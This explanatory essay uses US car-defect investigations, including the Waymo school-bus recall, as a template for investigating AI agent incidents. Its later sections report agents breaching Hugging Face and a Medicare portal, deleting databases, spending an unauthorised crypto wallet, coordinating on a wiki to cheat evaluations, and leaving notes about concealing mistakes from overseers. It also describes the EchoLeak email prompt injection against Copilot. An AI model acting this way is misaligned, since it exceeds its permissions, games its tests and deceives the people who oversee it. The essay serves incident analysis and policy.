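# Automotive defect investigation as a template for investigating AI agent incidents

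## What a car defect investigation is, and what an AI agent is

An automotive defect investigation is an official inquiry into whether a car model, or some part of it, has a fault that makes it unreasonably dangerous. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) conducts these inquiries, and manufacturers must fix any such fault free of charge. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes NHTSA as the federal agency primarily responsible for the safe deployment of automated vehicle technologies in passenger vehicles. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, so it has several years' experience investigating software that acts in the world by itself. AI agents are general-purpose AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools. They also act in the world and sometimes do harm.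 Rules for investigating that harm are only beginning to emerge, so the procedure for cars is an obvious candidate for a template.

### Policing cars after sale

NHTSA's powers come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). Its purpose, as stated in the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023) chapter, is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries. NHTSA mainly does this in two ways. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance requirements for vehicles and their equipment, and it pursues safety defects, which may exist even in a vehicle that meets every standard.

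In the United States, no official approves a car before it goes on sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), the manufacturer itself certifies that the vehicle meets the standards, and it may not do so if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. The alternative, type approval, requires government-mandated testing first. In *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, NHTSA defended self-certification on grounds of cost and speed, saying that manufacturers can bring new safety technology to market without waiting for lengthy tests. NHTSA has run its own programme to test vehicles for compliance after they go on sale since 1968, and it buys them from dealers, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

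None of the standards so far tests how a driverless car behaves in traffic, and NHTSA is only now working on that. Jonathan Morrison, its top official, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency would first ask the public and industry which “behavioral competencies” to require, and hoped to finish before the current presidential term ends. In September 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised “the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency” in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, though the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the strategy creates no new binding obligations.

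NHTSA relies on its power over defects. In an enforcement bulletin on automated technologies, NHTSA (2016) maintained that this power applies whether or not a standard covers the technology. This is part of the appeal for anyone designing a regime for AI agents, because a regulator with no agreed tests of good behaviour could still start by investigating failures that come to light.

### Defects, recalls and software

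Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines "defect" almost circularly, as including any defect in the performance, construction, components or material of a vehicle or its equipment. The courts have therefore had to work out what counts as one. A safety defect must also pose an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury if an accident happens. Poor seat upholstery may be a defect, but it falls outside NHTSA's remit. A fault that makes a parked car dangerous can be a safety defect, because the definition covers safety when the vehicle is not in operation.

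A recall is the legal process by which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and remedies it at no cost to the owner. The remedy can be a repair at a dealer's or a software update. The manufacturer must start the process itself by filing a report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of the defect. The report describes the fault, the vehicles affected, the risk and the proposed remedy. The manufacturer must then notify owners within 60 days of filing. Federal law doesn't require owners to bring their cars in, so the manufacturer must also report, for at least six quarters, what share of the vehicles it has repaired.

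US vehicle safety law, which dates from 1966, defines motor vehicle equipment as any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured, plus replacement parts, accessories, additions and certain protective devices such as motorcycle helmets. The definition doesn't mention software, but NHTSA said in a 2016 bulletin that it considers software, including code, data and updates made after sale, to be equipment. Some commenters on the draft questioned this reading, and the bulletin is guidance rather than a binding rule. Under NHTSA's reading, a software defect may count as a defect in the whole vehicle, and an update that fixes one fault may itself be defective. A company that supplies only the automated technology has its own duty to notify NHTSA of safety defects. NHTSA added that software that lets an outside device connect to the car could, in some circumstances, also be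 equipment. A law on agents would also have to settle what the product is and whose it is, and an agent has more parts that could count as the product.

### From report to recall

The Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) within NHTSA looks for vehicle safety defects and oversees recalls. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how ODI works. ODI first collects complaints from vehicle owners (then more than 6,000 a month), data that manufacturers must submit by law, and information from news stories, lawsuits, and police or insurance records. Staff then screen these reports, discarding those unrelated to vehicle safety and looking for patterns in the rest. If the evidence is strong enough, ODI opens a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and sends the manufacturer a letter demanding technical documents and details of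 similar incidents. If that does not settle the matter, ODI moves to a more detailed engineering analysis, in which investigators may test vehicles at NHTSA's research centre and question other manufacturers about comparable models. If the evidence then points to a safety defect and the manufacturer still has not acted, ODI can send a letter requesting a recall, and NHTSA can order one as a last resort. After a recall, ODI may open a recall query to examine whether the recall covered enough vehicles and whether the remedy worked. A separate inquiry, the audit query, concerns a company's legal duties, such as reporting on time.

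Few cases go through every stage. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints, of which 32,482 raised issues that needed further review. It oversaw 966 recalls but counted only 88 formal investigations. Most manufacturers had recalled their vehicles without a formal investigation, often after discussions with ODI. NHTSA's power to order a recall mostly influences manufacturers without being used. When a manufacturer recalls vehicles at the agency's urging during or after an investigation, NHTSA calls it an “influenced recall”.

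ODI receives tens of thousands of complaints and pursues only a few faults. To choose them, its investigators place each suspected fault on a grid of severity against frequency. Severity combines the worst likely injury with the chance that a driver would notice the trouble in time, and frequency is divided into five steps. On the generic version of the grid, a fault that can kill without warning enters the red zone at the second frequency step, while one that can kill but gives the driver reasonable warning enters it at the fourth. Frequency is a normalised rate, so calculating it requires the number of vehicles in use as well as the number that have failed. This is easy enough for ordinary cars, because manufacturers report their production figures every quarter.

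### Who is driving

The industry uses a scale from SAE, an engineering society, that divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). For an investigator, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but the human driver must monitor the road continually and be ready to steer, brake or accelerate, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Millions of private cars have such systems. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which are designed to do all of the driving within a defined set of conditions, the "operational design domain", without the driver's involvement. A Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is a familiar example.

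After a Level 2 crash, the fault may lie with the system, with the person who should have been watching it, or with a design that made poor supervision likely. In an ADS crash, the system was the driver. NHTSA found that some companies had misreported Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2.

Crash evidence is also usually easier to get from ADS vehicles, which tend to have many sensors and good data links, so their makers can usually report a crash quickly and in detail. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. The maker may also be unable to access the data on board, because a 2015 law gives the owner or lessee ownership of the data in a car's event data recorder, which stores readings from around the time of a crash. The law has exceptions, including for federal safety investigations.

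### What an AI agent is made of

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by interacting autonomously with the world. One of its examples is a customer-support agent that looks up a buyer's past orders before giving advice. The agent is built around a model, a trained network that takes in text and puts out text. A set of standing instructions, the system prompt, tells the model how to behave, and the customer's request, the user prompt, sets the task. Ordinary program code, called scaffolding, combines the two prompts and passes them to the model. When the model's output calls for an action, the scaffolding converts it into a request to a tool, in this case the order database. The tool's result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Permissions determine what the agent can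 do through its tools, for example whether it can only read the order history or can also issue refunds.

A failure can start in any of these places. If the database limits the number of requests, the support agent may fall back on generic advice even though nothing is wrong with the model. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged “white genocide” in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Another agent, which had remote access to its user's computer, made system changes that left the computer unusable. In that case, the agent's broad permissions mattered as much as the model's output.

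The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company or person that puts the agent to work and gives it tools and permissions. One company can be both, as OpenAI was with Operator, an agent that ran in OpenAI's own browser. Waymo likewise both develops its driving system and runs the service. In the support example they may well be two firms, in which case the developer knows how it trained the model and what it changed between versions, and the shop knows which tools it connected. Ezell and colleagues add that the user may hold some of the evidence, such as which accounts they gave the agent access to.

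An agent also has no fixed place on a scale like the SAE levels of driving automation. The same model can require approval before each action in one deployment and run unattended in another, so the investigator has to establish who, if anyone, was supervising it before asking whether they did so properly.

### What speaks for the comparison, and what strains it

The robotaxis in a fleet run copies of one program, and in a sense the users of one agent do too. A fault that shows up in one incident may therefore be present in every copy, which is the best reason to think a defect regime could work for agents. But the copies of an agent often share little besides the model. If a thousand deployers have added their own instructions and tools, it is unclear how much investigators could learn from one failure about the other 999 deployments.

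Developers also update agents often, as car companies now update driving software remotely. An update can quickly bring a correction to every user, but it can spread a fault just as fast. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. Investigators may be unable to examine the version that failed once the developer has replaced it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep change logs and, in severe cases, to give investigators access to the same version under the same conditions.

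AI companies, like carmakers, also hold records that investigators can use. An agent log, the record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and permissions during a task, could be more detailed than anything a car stores, because it may include the model's written reasoning, though that reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. The log may also not exist when an investigator asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

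A more fundamental difference is that a car has one job, while an agent's job is whatever the user asks for. A car's operational design domain states where and when it should be able to do its job. A user's request to an agent may be vague or conflict with the deployer's instructions, so an investigator may have no clear description of correct performance against which to measure a failure.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. For vehicles the natural unit is the mile, though NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to state how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Agents have no agreed unit. A count of tasks would treat a single web search the same as a day's programming. It is unclear whether any denominator would let a regulator compare two agents, or the same agent before and after a fix.

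Finally, a crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and somebody who knows about it, but an AI agent incident can go unnoticed. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after the report. If an attacker had found it first, nobody might have noticed the theft, and Microsoft might not have known it had anything to report.

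## One case in full: Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone leaves no wreck, and anyone on board may not know that it broke the law. Robotaxis from Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, illegally passed stopped school buses in at least two cities. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 such violations and Atlanta's schools nine. By then NHTSA had opened an investigation and Waymo had recalled its software, but violations continued after the recall. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked.

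While children get on or off, a school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm, called the stop arm. Every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median.

### A new release and an old feature

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The software already had this feature when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. According to Waymo's defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would slow or stop for a school bus, but the new prediction method could then cause the system to classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature would make the car drive on while the stop arm was still out. As with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update,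 the problem came from a combination of changes.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The company dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring.

An event on the same day in Atlanta became public because somebody filmed it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, describes a driverless Waymo coming out of a side street to the right of a bus that was letting children off. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down the other side past the stop arm. It is unclear whether this is the event in Waymo's chronology, in which the car slowed but did not stop. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times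 this year, videos show* reports that Waymo later said the bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, the Atlanta car may have had a different problem from the one in the recall report, because it had not detected the signals.

ODI opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October, citing media reports. It had no consumer complaints about the behaviour. It also had no reports from Waymo, since the Standing General Order covers crashes and there had been none. NHTSA still considered the likelihood of similar earlier incidents to be high, partly because Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week.

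### Nineteen videos from Austin

Cameras on Austin's school buses had been recording other Waymo violations since the first week of term. The school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor, BusPatrol, filters the footage, and the district's police then decide whether each clip shows a violation, as an assistant police chief explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. If it does, the district mails a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which in these cases is Waymo.

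Even so, the district looked for a pattern only when prompted by the news from Atlanta. Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, the same officer said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, and the police realized how serious the violations were only when they reviewed the video.

By October the cameras had caught 12 violations. On 29 October a lawyer for the district asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and to fix the problem at once. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates". Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's reply. In one of the five, a car drove on moments after a student crossed in front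 of it, while the student was still in the road.

Waymo said its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". The Austin TV station KXAN, whose report NewsNation carried, reviewed videos of the violations and saw children in six of them. Both accounts can be true, because a student who has crossed in front of the car is out of its path but may still have another lane to cross. The law makes drivers wait so that they don't have to judge where a child will go next.

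### The fix and the recall

Waymo had begun working on the problem before the district's first letter. In October its engineers noticed that its cars were passing buses with extended stop arms more often, and they traced the increase to the August release. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

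The five recent violations therefore did not establish that the update was "clearly not working as intended", as the district's lawyers claimed in their letter of 20 November. Some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because Waymo had sent its reassurance on the first day of a rollout that took almost two weeks, and the last of the five violations occurred on 14 November.

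NHTSA had seen the letter too. On 24 November, the director of ODI emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during the times the district had asked it to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall.

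The next day NHTSA sent Waymo a formal demand for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), covering every allegation of the behaviour from the previous three years. For each one, NHTSA wanted the software version, the location, how Waymo had learned of it and video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until 30 seconds after. It also wanted a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for others. NHTSA asked about the role of remote assistance, every relevant design change since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, so that it could calculate a rate. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

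Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo owned every one and had already updated them, so it had no owners to notify or repairs to schedule, and the recall changed nothing on the road. The recall put on record a declared defect, an explanation of the cause and a date by which the remedy was complete, all of which NHTSA could later check against events. The filing came almost six weeks after the committee had decided to correct the software. Whether Waymo met the deadline of five working days depends largely on whether its knowledge of a defect began with the engineers' analysis or with the board's decision.

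### Why Waymo kept driving at school hours

The district had demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused and told KXAN that its updates had meaningfully improved performance. The district's police said Waymo disagreed with their assessment of the risk. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it repeated that it considered the fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

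Waymo also pointed to its wider safety record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's other figures, which were 80% fewer crashes causing injury and 91% fewer causing serious injury. This record is a serious argument against taking the whole service off the road, since some passengers would presumably travel in cars driven by people instead. It is a weaker defence of how the cars behave around school buses, because none of the school bus incidents involved a collision and so the crash figures do not include them.

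Peña said that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week and that he was confident they did better than human drivers. He may be right, because human drivers often break the law around school buses. A national association of school transport officials estimates from surveys that drivers in the United States pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year, Blad reported. Austin's school police had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, of which Waymo's 19 would be fewer than three in a thousand. But this share is hard to interpret without knowing what share of encounters with Austin's school buses involve Waymos. Waymo's answer to NHTSA's question about encounters would give the company's number, but someone would still have to estimate the number for human drivers.

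The two kinds of driver also respond differently to a fine. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that violations by all drivers had fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since the partnership with BusPatrol began. He attributed the drop to fewer repeat offenders. A person who receives a citation may drive more carefully afterwards, but a citation to Waymo has that effect only if its engineers find the fault and change the software. The change can then reach every car.

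In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman asked what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic law. Koopman noted that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars. That would have kept the service running during school hours, though at some cost, while Waymo found out whether the fix worked.

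### After the fix

The first clear evidence against the fix came on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing it. The school district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that a Waymo passed an Austin bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute while students boarded.

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and they tested for four hours. According to Hafezizadeh, another two or three violations followed. On 19 December a Waymo drove through an opposing lane of traffic as a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total.

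The best-documented incident happened on 12 January 2026. The NTSB, which finds the probable cause of accidents but cannot order recalls, opened an investigation into the Austin incidents on 23 January (HWY26FH007). It published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. A Waymo with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the lane beside the Waymo then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. Then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No",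 and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. A car behind the Waymo did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

In this case the car had stopped correctly and did not move until a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software had classified the car as blocking the bus, so the November update may have worked as intended that morning. Waymo's design still allowed one mistaken reply to send the car past the stop arms. To judge how much the assistant was at fault, investigators would need to know what the assistant could see and whether the software checked the answer against its sensor data. NHTSA had asked about the criteria for such decisions almost six weeks earlier, in its December request.

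The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. It began investigating another after a Waymo passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. It has not yet published a probable cause for any of these incidents.

### The recall query and what the dates imply

On 6 November 2026 ODI opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it identified during the preliminary evaluation occurred after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation in favour of the query, according to Bot Mutiny's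 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA has not published the total, but we can estimate a rough minimum from the word "majority". All 19 violations in the district's November letter happened before the update was complete. If NHTSA counted all of them, it must know of at least 20 that happened afterwards. The Austin district had reported only about five more by mid-January, so NHTSA probably knows of many incidents that the district had not made public by then, from later months or from other places.

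Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if they had become much rarer, however, because the August release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the recall query. Austin's school district recorded 1.5 violations a week before the fix and roughly 0.6 a week in the eight weeks after it, which suggests that they did become rarer, though those eight weeks included school holidays and the numbers are small. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer break, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. The fix may have made the cars considerably safer around buses without making them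 safe enough.

The earliest violations are another problem for Waymo's account. The district's videos run from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and KXAN reported that the first violation came in the first week of school. Waymo dated the faulty release 20 August and did not deploy it broadly until mid-September, so it is unlikely to have caused the August violations. Atlanta's count starts even earlier, in May. The recall report links only 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September, although Waymo had already received the district's record of all 19 violations. At least seven of those 19 therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not traced them to this one.

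The recall probably addressed only one of several causes. Cars were already passing stopped school buses before the August release, and the cause may have remained after the November update, which would explain some of the later violations. The mistake on 12 January was of a third kind, and correcting how the software treats priority vehicles could not have prevented it. Waymo's explanation of the defect can be accurate and still not account for most of NHTSA's incidents.

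## What AI agents have done, and what the law now makes companies report

Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations because its buses carried cameras. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can observe agents at work this way, so incidents usually become public only when the company, a victim or a curious outsider writes about them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. In June 2026, one of its agents also breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government did not find out until September. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make developers report some incidents, but none clearly covers the Australian breach.

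### How OpenAI came to publish its incidents

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. The breach was public by 21 July.

A second incident took far longer to become public. For about two months from mid-May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, to swap tips on how to cheat at the tasks OpenAI was assessing them on. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported more than 15,000 edits by agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, documented the activity. OpenAI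 confirmed it in September, only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quoted OpenAI's explanation that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. Whether an incident resembles earlier ones is a reasonable test for a company deciding what is newsworthy, but it would be a bad one for a regulator. The nineteenth video from Austin mattered because it was similar to the first eighteen. Outside researchers later found traces of the agents elsewhere, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026).

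OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events, and in mid-September it published its own framework and six reports. Forlini (2026) noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still choose not to disclose cases.

### The 19 cases

All of the cases are examples of what researchers call misalignment, in which a model ignores its instructions or does something its developer neither authorised nor wanted. They vary widely in seriousness. Some were confined to OpenAI's own systems. A model in training wrote notes telling its future self that it need not be subservient to humans, and another left itself notes about concealing mistakes from the person overseeing it. One group of agents used an internal software repository to ask each other for help.

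Other cases reached the outside world. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the most recently disclosed cases, two of which OpenAI labelled "critical". In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. OpenAI did not name the website. In the other, a model that was meant to look up public data changed live systems while doing so. On 26 June, a third model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, which its testers had not given it.

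In the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether it should take the action, and the model then took it. That makes the logs valuable evidence if somebody reads them. OpenAI did not discover the cryptocurrency payment until September. In the hospital case, another AI model graded the agent's work but did not consistently flag the behaviour.

Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The latest happened on 6 October, and OpenAI added it to the page within ten days. By then OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. One quick disclosure proves little, but it fits the idea that much of the earlier delay occurred because OpenAI wasn't looking for such cases.

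The total of 19 understates the number of events. The notes about subservience alone appeared 27 times, and OpenAI said only that the notes about concealment had appeared "many" times. Outsiders also can't tell what OpenAI left out. The list is good evidence that agents do these things, but not of how often they do them.

### The Medicare breach

The dates of the Australian incident are better documented than those of any other agent incident so far, because the government had to table almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services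 Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted anything.

Services Australia did not notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. By the morning of 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese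 had announced the breach, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it and at least 29 more to send its email, and the announcement came 14 days after that. A reporting deadline would normally run from discovery, so it could have shortened only the second period. The first depends on whether a developer has to monitor its agents. The third depended partly on where the email went. Sending it to a designated official who expected such reports might have avoided most of the nine days it took to reach the prime minister's office.

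The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had built its procedures for malicious cyber activity, not for an incident like this one, so officials were slow to see its wider importance. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

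### When an agent deletes the customer's data

OpenAI's cases come mostly from training and testing. In ordinary business use, the victim is typically the customer, who tends to notice quickly. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records that the agent did so despite repeated instructions to make no changes. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, discovered the loss himself and described it on X within days, and Replit's chief executive responded publicly.

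In July 2026, several developers made a similar complaint that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). This entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents adds that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. An AI system wrote the summary, so it is better treated as a lead than as a finding. It also does not establish what access the developers had given the model, which an investigator would need to know.

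Both cases are public because customers complained. A firm whose agent has destroyed its own clients' data has good reasons not to complain, and its contract with the supplier may let it settle quietly. We can't tell from either case how many such firms there are.

Catalogues of agent incidents that draw on public reports have the same gaps as those reports. The registry that Kumar and colleagues built holds 487 records of agent-related events, of which 92 are failures with no attacker involved. In 87 of those 92, someone suffered a real consequence. Harmless failures are seldom written up, so this 95% share can't be taken as the rate at which agent failures do damage, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate rates. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, shows how much the public record depends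 on a few companies. Of the 24 cases it took from public documents, 21 came from safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic appears so often because it reported its incidents, so its count is not evidence that its agents are the worst.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. As enacted, it requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises these kinds of incident:

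- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

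A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A break-in that hurts nobody therefore counts only if it shows that the model deceived its developer and that the risk of catastrophe is materially greater. Some of OpenAI's 19 cases come closer to meeting this test than the break-ins do. For example, a model that leaves itself notes about hiding mistakes from its overseer is arguably deceiving its developer. OpenAI could still answer that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and it would make that judgement before anyone else did.

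New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the legislature, its definition of an incident closely follows California's. The reporting deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, much shorter than California's 15 days. But because the deadline runs from that determination, a company that investigates slowly could start its 72 hours after a prompt company's 15 days had ended. Waymo's recall raised the same difficulty, since its engineers understood the school bus problem weeks before its board declared a defect.

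These definitions explain why Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". States can still act under other laws. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face breach, and 15 states have demanded that evidence be preserved, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

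### The European Union's two channels

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. An agent could in principle fall under both.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the EU market, to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers ordinarily have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure.

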